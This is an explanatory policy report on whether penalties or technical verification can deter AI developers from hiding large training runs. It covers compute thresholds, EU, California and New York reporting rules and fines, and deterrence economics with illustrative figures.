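# Deterrence by penalties versus technical assurance against unreported AI training runs

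## What is an unreported training run, and why is it hard to prove there was none?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially changes one. Thousands of specialised chips process a large body of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters. For the largest models this usually takes two to four months. Because the biggest runs tend to produce the most capable models, some laws require developers to declare runs above a certain size to a public authority, and proposed treaties would require states to declare them to one another. An unreported run is one that a developer was required to declare under such a rule but left out or understated.

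A regulator who receives a list of declared runs can examine every entry, but cannot tell from the list whether one is missing. Showing that the list is complete, meaning that it includes every run it should, is much harder than showing that any single entry is accurate. One response is deterrence, which uses penalties to make developers expect to lose more than they gain by hiding a run. Another is technical assurance, which is evidence from hardware, records or inspection that supports a developer's claim without relying on the developer's word.

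### Measuring the size of a run

The size of a training run is its training compute, the total arithmetic its chips perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a limit applies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that training compute is an appealing measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it from hardware use without seeing the model, and it roughly tracks both cost and capability. However, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so the models just under a fixed threshold grow more capable over time.

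The simplest estimate multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. For language models it typically lies between 20% and 60%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed close to 10^15 operations per second in the usual number format. (People who count chips of different types often convert them into H100-equivalents, one unit being the capacity of one H100.) Suppose a developer runs 4,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

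4,000 × 10^15 × 7,800,000 × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just above the threshold in EU law, and the cluster is small by industry standards. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s, and xAI had 100,000 H100s in a single cluster by July 2024.

Another way to estimate training compute, without hardware data, is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model processes in training, then by six. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed count.

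### What developers must declare

In the European Union, Article 52 of the AI Act requires providers to report general-purpose models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks) if they have "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will.

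The words "becomes known" mean that the duty to notify can apply before a model crosses the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate total training compute before starting the large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general abilities, because developers allocate their chips before it begins. If the estimate crosses the threshold, the provider should notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. Otherwise, the provider should keep monitoring its compute use and notify if the total later crosses the threshold.

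It is unsettled whether any of this applies to a model that its developer never places on the EU market. The Act applies to providers who place general-purpose models on the Union market, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise ties the duty to models "to be placed on the EU market". On a plain reading, a developer that trains a very large model and intends to keep it in-house has no duty to notify. However, the Commission treats an in-house model as placed on the market if the company needs it to serve outside customers or if its use affects people's rights in the Union.

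Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls the matter an open question and finds a different argument more persuasive. Under Recital 97 of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, and companies usually build a powerful model into some system before their staff use it. But the same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. On the Commission's reading, the duty therefore covers an in-house model that runs a service sold in Europe, but probably not a model that a foreign developer trains and uses only abroad, for its own research. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative answer.

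The uncertainty makes it harder, even in principle, to judge whether the Commission's files are complete. A developer can withhold a notification and, if asked, say that it never intended to release the model in Europe. A run's absence from the files may therefore be either a violation or lawful.

The United States once had a more direct rule. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including planned ones. Erben and colleagues note that it also required them to report the existence and location of computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. An official with both lists could look for missing runs by asking what each large cluster had been doing. But the cluster threshold was so high that the 4,000 chips in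 the example above would fall far below it.

Two later state laws, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, regulate developers rather than runs. Both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify developers of frontier models, and require the larger ones to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither appears to require developers to declare a run because of its size. SB 53 does cover models that stay inside the company. Pistillo quotes its requirement that large frontier developers assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. A Californian developer that kept a dangerous model secret could therefore breach the law, but California has no register of runs to check for a missing entry.

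### Four ways a run can go missing

Erben and colleagues divide non-compliance into under-reporting a model's compute and failing to declare the model at all. A finer division is useful because a regulator would have to look in different places for each case.

A developer can declare a run and understate its compute. In the worked example, a developer who reports 30% utilisation instead of 40% arrives at about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, even if it reports its chips and training days truthfully. A low figure can also be honest, because two developers could count the compute for the same run differently and arrive at totals on opposite sides of the threshold. Recital 111 of the AI Act lists generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model, among the activities that enhance a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this but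 would leave the compute used to generate it out of the total, arguing that such data can serve many models and does not itself change any model's parameters.

A developer can also split a run into parts. It might rent chips from several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole run, or train several models separately and combine them afterwards. For some combined models, Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest component. They concede that a developer could then hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, though they see no evidence so far that this would become common. The European Commission rules out the simplest kind of splitting by treating all later training by the provider, or on its behalf, as work on the same model. But a firm that modifies another company's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it adds more than a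 third of the original compute. If one firm trains a model with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 0.25 × 10^25, the total passes the threshold and neither firm seems obliged to notify. This is an unreported run if the firms are secretly acting together, but if they are independent, the rule doesn't cover it.

A developer can also hide a training run on a declared cluster, a group of AI chips that the regulator has been told about, by describing the work as something else, such as answering customers' queries or running small experiments. This is easier on a large cluster, since the run in the example would occupy 4% of a cluster of 100,000 H100s for three months. Ordinary monitoring may also miss the run. According to Erben and colleagues, the standard utilisation figure does not distinguish training from inference (the use of a finished model) when both share a chip, although they expect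 such sharing to be rare in the largest runs.

Finally, the developer can use an undeclared cluster, which the regulator has not been told about. Logs and meters don't help if inspectors don't know the cluster exists. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so a European regulator would depend heavily on other governments to find undeclared clusters there. The search is somewhat easier because, as Erben and colleagues note, relatively few actors have clusters big enough for a run above the EU threshold, and those clusters are fairly concentrated geographically. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case, in which an actor assembles a large but decentralised collection of chips instead of one big data centre.

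### Why a declared run is easier to check

An inspector can test a declared run because the developer has named the chips, the dates and the model. The inspector can compare the compute estimate based on hardware with the one based on parameters and data, ask for logs and look for contradictions. The comparison is imprecise, since the two estimates can differ by a factor of two in good faith. Erben and colleagues give a gap of more than a factor of ten as their example of an implausible one, so the utilisation trick described above would pass unnoticed. But the inspector has only one run to check, and a developer who wants the regulator to accept its figure has a reason to help.

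To prove that no unreported training run took place, someone has to find every chip that could have taken part and account for what it did over the whole period. Honest declarations can't prove this, however many there are, because a single hidden run would make the claim false. Baker and colleagues divide the work into two tasks. Verifiers must account for the use of the AI data centres they know about, and they must also show that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

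Unreported runs are hard to rule out even in known data centres. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and a run of 10^25 FLOP is about 3% of that. To rule out such a run by accounting alone, a regulator would have to explain the cluster's work to within 3%. An outsider who knows only that utilisation is between 20% and 60% cannot be nearly that precise, though dedicated meters and complete logs could do much better. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the margin is about a third of the cluster's output, which is much easier to meet. But clusters keep growing, and if the threshold stays fixed, the margin shrinks as they do. Even a perfect account of every known cluster would not rule out a run on an unknown one.

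### Deterrence and technical assurance at their strongest

Advocates of deterrence can reply that the regulator may not need to prove completeness at all. If developers expect to lose more from discovery than they gain from hiding, they will declare, and the list will be complete because nobody had a reason to shorten it. In its simplest form the condition is:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from concealment

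The chance of detection is the probability that someone discovers a hidden run and proves it, and the gain from concealment is what the developer gains by hiding the run instead of obeying the rule. Deterrence doesn't require inspecting every chip, because a large run needs engineers, chips, electricity and a lot of money, and each of these leaves witnesses or records that may surface years later. Deterrence also needs no new hardware and spares developers from opening their systems to outsiders. This is useful because, as Erben and colleagues warn, cloud companies may resist checks that could compromise their clients' confidentiality.

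Penalties can deter unreported training runs only if discovery is likely enough and developers believe that it is. The penalty must outweigh the gain from hiding a run and fall on whoever hid it. It must also come before the hidden model has done irreversible harm.

The first argument for technical assurance is that penalties don't deter everyone. Baker and colleagues look for checks that work even against states determined to conceal a violation. Evidence of what chips did is reliable no matter how much the developer stood to gain, and it can reveal a run that is still under way. It also gives other parties a reason to keep their own promises. A state that cannot see whether its rivals comply may refuse to limit itself, because it could end up at a strategic disadvantage if it alone holds back.

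Proving that no unreported run took place is hard because the evidence has to cover every group of chips that could have carried out a run above the threshold, including undeclared ones. The evidence must also withstand tampering by the chips' owners, and the verification process must not leak their models, data or code. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually meet these requirements, but they expect that checks built into or attached to chips could still be circumvented until research makes substantial progress.

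A regulator can combine penalties with technical checks. A check that finds only some hidden runs does not prove that every run was reported, but it raises the chance of detection and so lowers the penalty needed for deterrence. Penalties can also discourage developers from obstructing the checks. A developer can turn an inspector away or delete a log, but Baker and colleagues suggest that a rule could make such refusal a violation in itself and let the other parties presume that it hides a real one. This would help because it is far easier to prove that a developer refused an inspection than that it trained a model in secret.

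## How large must a penalty be to make concealment unprofitable?

The arithmetic of deterrence goes back to the economist Gary Becker. His *Crime and Punishment* (1968) assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something legal. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as burglary, so it also fits a company deciding whether to leave a training run off its declaration.

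### The smallest penalty that deters

Becker's model has three main quantities: the income from an offence (Y), the probability of conviction (p) and the punishment converted into money (f). An offender who gets away with it keeps Y, and one who doesn't is left with Y − f. On average, the offender receives

p(Y − f) + (1 − p)Y = Y − pf

For a hidden training run, Y is the gain from concealment and p is the chance of detection. Hiding the run stops paying once pf is larger than Y, which is the condition for deterrence given earlier. Rearranged, it shows how large the penalty has to be:

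penalty > gain from concealment ÷ chance of detection

If the penalty is fixed, the expected penalty equals the gain from concealment when the chance of detection is the gain divided by the penalty. If hiding a run is worth $200 million and the fine is $1 billion, this break-even chance is 20%.

Detection here requires proof, so it is usually less likely than suspicion. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone suspects a hidden run, a 50% chance that investigators then obtain evidence, and a 50% chance that the evidence convinces a court. The chance of detection is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%.

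In Becker's model, an offender who is caught pays a fine but keeps the gain. If a court also confiscates the gain, the fine can be slightly smaller. At a 10% chance of detection, it must exceed nine times the gain instead of ten. Confiscation is hard to carry out fully here, because even if a court orders a developer to delete a model, its engineers keep what they learned from training it.

### The gain depends on the rule

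How much a developer gains by hiding a training run depends on what the law requires. If the law only requires notification, the developer can train and sell the model either way, so hiding the run saves little more than paperwork and any duties that follow from notifying. If the developer needs a licence before starting, hiding the run saves months of waiting, which may be valuable in a race with competitors. If the law prohibits the run, a developer that complies has no model, so the gain from concealment is the whole value of the run.

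The table gives each rule an invented gain. The dollar figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real company.

| What the developer avoids by hiding the run | Gain from concealment | Fine needed at a 50% chance of detection | Fine needed at a 10% chance of detection | Fine needed at 10%, if payment comes three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | $20 million | $40 million | $200 million | $346 million |
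| A licensing delay | $200 million | $400 million | $2 billion | $3.5 billion |
| A ban | $5 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion | $86 billion |

The last column allows for delay. A developer that discounts future money at 20% a year values a dollar due in three years at 1 ÷ 1.2³, or about 58 cents, today. A fine due in three years therefore has to be 1.2³, or about 1.7, times as large as an immediate one to hurt as much. At a discount rate of 10%, the factor would be only 1.33. It also shrinks if the developer has to wait for its gain, and a court could offset the delay entirely by charging interest at the developer's discount rate.

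An enforcement system that is strong enough for one rule could be too weak for another. A 10% chance of detection and a $1 billion fine would give a developer good reason to report a training run, but not to wait for a licence or obey a ban. Proposals to prohibit very large runs therefore need much stronger enforcement than today's reporting duties do.

### Why larger fines stop working

In theory, a government could make up for weak detection with very large fines. Inspectors cost money, while a fine only transfers it, so fines cost society almost nothing. If offenders care only about the average outcome, a government can halve the chance of detection, double the fine and deter just as many people for less money. Becker takes this reasoning to its limit, where the cheapest policy combines a near-zero chance of detection with an extremely large fine. If that worked in practice, regulators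 would hardly need technical assurance.

One obstacle is that a court cannot collect more than the offender owns. Shavell (1986) analysed this problem for accidents in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000 will behave as if the liability were $30,000. In another example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company could lose at most $100 million.

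The same ceiling applies to fines for concealment. Suppose a developer has $3 billion in assets, and a court that catches it takes everything, including the proceeds of the hidden run. Obeying leaves the developer with its assets. Hiding leaves it with its assets plus the gain if nobody finds out, and with nothing if somebody does. Hiding is therefore unprofitable only if the chance of detection exceeds

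gain ÷ (assets + gain)

For the three gains in the table, this comes to 0.7%, 6% and 62.5%. At a 10% chance of detection, a fine could still deter this developer from evading a notification or licence requirement, but no fine could deter it from evading the ban. A statutory fine of $500 billion would deter it no more than one of $50 billion.

The largest technology companies could pay much more than $3 billion. But much of a specialist AI developer's value lies in its staff, reputation and unreleased models, and this value may collapse when the violation is discovered. A rich company could also place the hidden run in a subsidiary that owns very little.

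Among the remedies Shavell considers, compulsory liability insurance works well if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If they can't, insured firms may take less care than before. An insurer of AI developers would have the same difficulty as the regulator in finding hidden runs, and a policy that paid fines for deliberate concealment would defeat the purpose of the fines. Governments could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets, but Shavell notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that this can shut out firms with few assets that ought to be allowed to operate. Extending liability to a parent company is more promising, provided that the parent has money to lose and enough control over the developer to prevent the violation.

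A low chance of detection and a developer's inability to pay both make the expected penalty too small. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that earlier writers used the terms for these two problems interchangeably, and they propose keeping them apart. The distinction is useful here because a larger fine can make up for a low chance of detection but not for an inability to pay.

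Very large penalties may also make judges and juries unwilling to convict, as Becker suggests. He notes that English law once prescribed death for many lesser crimes, although courts seldom carried it out. If lawmakers raise a fine from $50 billion to $100 billion and the chance of conviction falls from 10% to 5% as a result, the expected penalty is still $5 billion.

This reluctance is partly reasonable, because enforcers make mistakes. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that two kinds of error weaken deterrence. Missing guilty parties lowers the cost of breaking the rule, and penalising innocent ones makes obedience less attractive. Suppose a regulator examines a developer with a probability of 10%, misses 30% of the violations it examines, and wrongly finds a violation in 10% of the honest cases. The difference between what a dishonest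 and an honest developer can expect to pay is then

0.1 × fine × (1 − 0.3 − 0.1)

The fine has to be about $83 billion to outweigh a gain of $5 billion. Every honest developer would then face an expected penalty of more than $800 million for something it had not done. Wrongful findings are a real possibility because honest estimates of a training run's compute can differ widely.

Finally, the person who decides to hide a run may not be the one who pays the penalty. Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of her company and expects to earn $30 million if a model is ready a year early. A $2 billion fine would cost her $2 million through her shares, so with a 10% chance of detection, her expected loss is $200,000. She may also have left the company by the time anyone finds the run. The company can reclaim her pay if her contract allows it, but it can't recover more than she owns, so Shavell's problem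 applies to individuals as well as companies.

### Does certainty matter more than severity?

In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but research on actual offenders suggests that the two are not equivalent. In *Deterrence*, which restates and refines the conclusions of his 2013 review, Nagin finds that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Tyler (2024) draws a similar conclusion from the wider literature, ranking the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

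Nagin relies on five studies of imprisonment that he considers convincing. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect. Two studies found no convincing evidence that offending drops when young people reach the age at which adult courts can sentence them. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. The law reduced their arrest rate by about 20%, but the cost of the long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. By contrast, a randomised trial found that the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail strongly motivated people to pay overdue court fines. Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence adds little, while a modest punishment can work well if it is nearly certain.

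Becker knew of the same pattern from judges and early statistical work, and interpreted it as a sign that offenders like risk. Someone who enjoys a gamble is deterred more by a higher chance of losing than by a proportionally larger loss.

These findings apply only partly to AI companies. Nagin's evidence concerns individuals, mostly people facing prison for street crimes. Long sentences may add so little deterrence partly because a twentieth year in prison seems remote to someone contemplating a robbery. A company with lawyers and accountants is more likely to calculate the expected penalty, and a fine twice as large costs it twice as much money. This research therefore doesn't prove that large fines fail to deter companies.

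Even so, there are two separate reasons to expect certainty to matter more than severity for AI developers. First, a developer whose fine already exceeds its assets will ignore any further increase but will still respond to a higher chance of detection. It therefore behaves like Becker's risk-lover even if its managers dislike gambling. Second, Nagin observes that people can lose their jobs and standing because of an arrest alone, whatever the sentence. A company that hides a run may likewise lose customers, staff and government contracts once the public finds out. If discovery costs a developer $1 billion in lost business, a 10% chance of discovery means an expected loss of $100 million. That is enough, without any fine, to deter the developer from dodging a notification rule when doing so would gain it $20 million. But when evading a ban would gain it $5 billion, the lost business only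 reduces the fine needed from $50 billion to $49 billion.

### Lower penalties for developers who confess

A regulator can also try to get developers to reveal hidden runs themselves. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a violator can confess and pay a certain penalty, or stay silent and risk a larger one. A violator who cares only about the average outcome will confess if

penalty for confessing ≤ chance of detection × full penalty

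With a full fine of $2 billion and a 10% chance of detection, the penalty for confessing can be at most $200 million, a discount of 90%. If the chance of detection is 50%, a discount of 50% is enough. The discount therefore has to be larger when detection is less likely. It should also shrink as investigators gather evidence, because the developer becomes more likely to lose the case.

In the model, such a large discount doesn't weaken deterrence, because a developer that plans to hide a run expects to pay $200 million whether it later confesses or stays silent. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to investigate those who confess. Kaplow and Shavell add that an early report can limit the damage, as when a company reveals a toxic spill in time for others to contain it. An early report of a training run could let the regulator examine a dangerous model before its developer releases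 it or builds on it.

Confession is less useful for proving that a developer has reported all its runs. Kaplow and Shavell note that one confession can close a case when the police know that a crime has happened, but when an authority has to examine people to find out whether any of them broke a rule, one person's confession leaves open whether others did too. An authority looking for hidden training runs is usually in the second situation, so a developer that confesses to one run has not shown that there are no others.

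The developers with the most to hide are the least likely to come forward. Kaplow and Shavell note that some violators may stay silent because the discount is too small, because they don't realise that they have broken a rule, or because they know that discovery is unlikely in their own case. If a regulator sets the penalty for confessing at $200 million, assuming a 10% chance of detection, it will not persuade a developer whose secret cluster has only a 1% chance of discovery, because that developer would pay at most $20 million for confessing. The offer is more likely to attract a company that has miscounted its compute and fears that an auditor will notice. Competition authorities, which use similar discounts against cartels, have an advantage because each cartel member must worry that another will confess first.

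Heavy corporate fines can discourage a company from looking for its own violations, a problem the legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman analysed in 1997. It arises when employees break a rule without their superiors' approval, for example when a research team mislabels a large training run. An internal audit makes such violations less likely, but it also produces evidence against the company.

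Suppose that without audits there is a 4% chance of a mislabelled run and a 10% chance that the authorities find out about it. With audits, the chance of a violation falls to 2%, but the chance that the authorities learn of it rises to 60%. If the fine is $2 billion, the company's expected penalty is

- without audits: 0.04 × 0.1 × $2 billion = $8 million
- with audits: 0.02 × 0.6 × $2 billion = $24 million

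The audits halve the number of violations and triple the expected fine. Doubling the fine would make the problem worse, because the company would then save $32 million by not auditing, instead of $16 million. A regulator could solve this by cutting the fine to less than a third of its usual level for companies that audit themselves and report what they find, or by penalising the failure to audit. Neither measure helps if senior managers ordered the concealment, because they already know about the run.

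### Personal liability, daily fines and exclusion from the market

Supporters of deterrence can answer many of these objections by proposing penalties other than a single corporate fine, such as prosecuting the individuals responsible. Shavell observes that the threat of prison can influence people who would not be careful if they had only their assets to lose. It also applies to the executive in the earlier example, whose shares gave her so little reason to worry. Nagin's evidence suggests that the sentence need not be long if punishment is likely. The main difficulty is proving who knew about the run and who decided to hide it. Discounts for confession can also make individuals harder to prosecute. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, note that schemes that reduce a company's penalty if it reports often also protect the employees involved.

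A fine that grows each day can more than offset the benefit a developer gets from paying later. At $10 million a day, a run hidden for three years would cost the developer about $11 billion once discovered. But a daily fine also makes confession more expensive the longer the developer stays silent, so after a year or two it may prefer to keep hiding the run unless the regulator forgives most of the accumulated amount. The regulator also cannot collect more than the developer owns.

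Exclusion from the market can cost a developer more than its present assets, because it also takes away future profits. A young company with little money may expect to earn billions, which it would lose if it could no longer sell its models or rent chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies renting out computing power restrict access for customers who break the rules. This could stop a developer from training its next model without waiting for a court to collect a fine. However, the paper acknowledges that some AI companies run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the firms that do, and a duty to cut off customers is hard to enforce when the customer and the provider are the same company. A ban on sales would do little to deter a developer that never meant to sell the hidden model, and a government that depends on the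 developer's products may be reluctant to impose one.

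## What penalties do today's laws carry, and would they deter?

The European Union, California and New York can all fine AI developers that withhold information about their largest models. Only the EU clearly requires developers to report a model because of its training compute, and only its fines can be high enough to matter to a large company.

### The maximum fines

The European Commission enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. According to its *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (its total sales) in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Failing to notify the Commission of a model above the compute threshold should count as a breach, since the article covers all "relevant provisions" of the Act.

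Article 101 caps the fine. It also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow until a company complies, but gives no amount for them. The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #11* that fines under the Act depend on the turnover of the whole corporate group. A developer therefore should not be able to reduce the fine by placing a hidden run in a small subsidiary.

California's SB 53 sets a much lower maximum penalty. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. The penalty applies only to frontier-model developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

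A developer that hides a run could still break SB 53. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. The law also prohibits them from making materially false statements about such risks, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer left a secret model out of its summaries for three years, and a court counted each summary as a separate violation, the penalties would total at most $12 million.

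California considered larger penalties. According to a California Legislature analysis, legislators cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, linked the fine to the cost of the computing power. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, puts the limits in SB 1047 at 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If the compute for a run cost $500 million, those limits would be $50 million and $150 million.

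New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the state's Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's, these fines apply per violation, not per day.

### Would these fines deter concealment?

A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover faces a maximum EU fine of $600 million. Dividing the three invented gains from the previous section by this fine gives the break-even chance of detection for each rule:

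- notification, where hiding a run gains $20 million: 3%
- a licensing delay, where it gains $200 million: 33%
- a ban, where it gains $5 billion: above 100%

The EU requires notification rather than a licence, so its fine looks large enough to deter a hidden run if the authorities can find and prove about one in thirty. But notification also brings duties to assess and reduce a model's risks. If avoiding those duties saved the developer several months, its gain could be closer to $200 million. If the developer paid the fine three years later, the previous section's 20% discount rate would raise the break-even chance of being caught to about 6% in the first case and 58% in the second.

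The same fine could not enforce a ban. A developer would need annual turnover of about $167 billion for a 3% fine to equal a $5 billion gain, and even then, the fine would cancel out the gain only if discovery were certain.

A $1 million fine deters none of the three violations, even if discovery is certain, because the smallest gain is 20 times as large. The same is true of New York's $3 million penalty and of the $12 million that a Californian developer might owe for failing to report for three years.

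Turnover is also a poor guide to how much a young developer could gain. A start-up that spends billions on training but sells very little would owe at most €15 million in the EU, the maximum fine for any provider with less than €500 million in turnover. That is roughly what evading a notification duty gains in the example, so the fine would deter the start-up only if discovery were almost certain. In California, the start-up would owe no civil penalty until its revenue passed $500 million.

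Even the EU's fine would cost the executive in the previous section only $600,000 through her shares, while she expected to earn $30 million from a hidden run.

### What else a developer could lose

The Commission can do more than fine a provider. Its AI Office can evaluate a model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. If the developer in the example makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, keeping its products off that market for six months would cost it $2 billion in sales, more than three times the maximum fine. However, restricting a hidden model that a developer keeps for its own research would not reduce sales, because the model isn't on the market.

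A developer that is caught could also lose customers and government contracts. The law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* lists loss of public goodwill as a risk alongside California's fine. At a 10% chance of detection, losing about 1% of a year's sales would be enough to deter the developer in the example from evading a notification duty, and a scandal could plausibly cost that much. Deterring it from evading a ban would take a loss of two and a half years of sales.

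Reputation may still be a weak deterrent against the mildest violation, failing to notify the European Commission. Customers who would abandon a company for secretly training a dangerous model may not care about a missed notification.

Investors could sue if a developer misled them and their shares lost value when the truth came out. But investors might welcome news of a powerful secret model. Any fall in the share price would then come mainly from expected fines and lost business, so lawsuits would add little deterrence where those were small.

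### How the EU has used its powers so far

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine model providers on 2 August 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. The most credible date is 24 August, given by Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers and he also gives the title of the requests. Mondaq gives 29 August and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives 1 September, but these dates may refer to further letters or to the public announcement.

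The requests were binding in practice, although their title, "Simple request for information", suggests that companies could choose whether to answer. According to Mondaq, companies do have that choice when the AI Office sends a simple request about certain AI systems, meaning products that use a model, although a misleading answer can still lead to a fine. Requests to model providers fall under Article 91 instead. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply with an Article 91 request, with no exception for simple ones. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, also reports that refusing a request is punishable in itself.

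An incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply carries the same maximum fine as a refusal if the company acted intentionally or negligently. If the Commission asks about a hidden run, the developer has to confess, refuse to answer or lie. A refusal is easy to prove, but to prove a lie the Commission would still need evidence of the run. With that evidence, the developer could no longer blame a miscount, and it would not help much to argue that the duty to notify never applied because the model was not for sale in Europe.

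It is unclear whether the Commission could impose one maximum fine for the missing notification and another for the false reply. If it could, the developer with $20 billion in turnover would face $1.2 billion in fines, and the break-even chance of detection in the licensing-delay case would fall from 33% to 17%.

According to Mondaq, one set of the Commission's first requests dealt with safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another set, about copyright and training content, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. On this description, the Commission did not ask anyone to list all their large training runs. A developer might contest such a request, because Mondaq describes the power to request information as covering what is needed to show compliance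 with Articles 53 and 55, while the duty to notify is in Article 52. The Commission also has to know that a developer exists before it can send a request.

Mondaq describes these requests as a step before formal proceedings and mentions no fines so far. In an FAQ, the European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice". This could help honest companies correct mistakes, but it does little to worry a developer that is hiding a run and can limit the discussion to its declared models.

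The AI Office also has few people to look for hidden runs. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it has 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. The organisation Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

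A developer may also doubt that the Commission would impose a large fine on an American company. Soares reports that after Brussels announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers anyway, arguing that the whole system's credibility depends on it. If a developer expects the Commission to impose the full $600 million in only half of the cases it could prove, and nothing in the rest, the break-even chance of detection for a licensing delay doubles to 67%.

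From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish annual reports on employees' disclosures, and its Office of Emergency Services must do the same for serious safety incidents. The reports will partly show how SB 53 works in practice, but neither office has to look for undeclared training runs.

### Daily fines in proposed laws

American legislators have proposed much larger penalties, often charged to developers for each day of a violation. PYMNTS reports in *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* that the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Mills reports that they introduced it on 24 September and that it would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

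A House bill, H.R. 9477, would allow fines of up to $2 million per violation and treat each day as a separate offence, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. It would also bar authorities from using as evidence against a developer any material the developer created only to prepare a report. This could make heavy fines less likely to discourage companies from auditing themselves.

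New York legislators have proposed a successor to the RAISE Act that would fine developers up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* (PYMNTS). The bill would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, including a start-up with large training runs but few sales. A senior officer would have to certify the company's filings, which could make it easier to establish who knew about an unreported run.

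The table applies these rates to a run that a developer hides for three years. It assumes that hiding the run violates the proposed law and that every day counts toward the penalty.

| Proposal | Maximum fine per day | Total after three years | Break-even chance: notification | Break-even chance: licensing delay | Break-even chance: ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner, Schatz and Kim's bill | $250,000 | $274 million | 7% | 73% | above 100% |
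| New York's proposed successor, first violation | $1 million | $1.1 billion | 2% | 18% | above 100% |
| H.R. 9477 | $2 million | $2.2 billion | 1% | 9% | above 100% |

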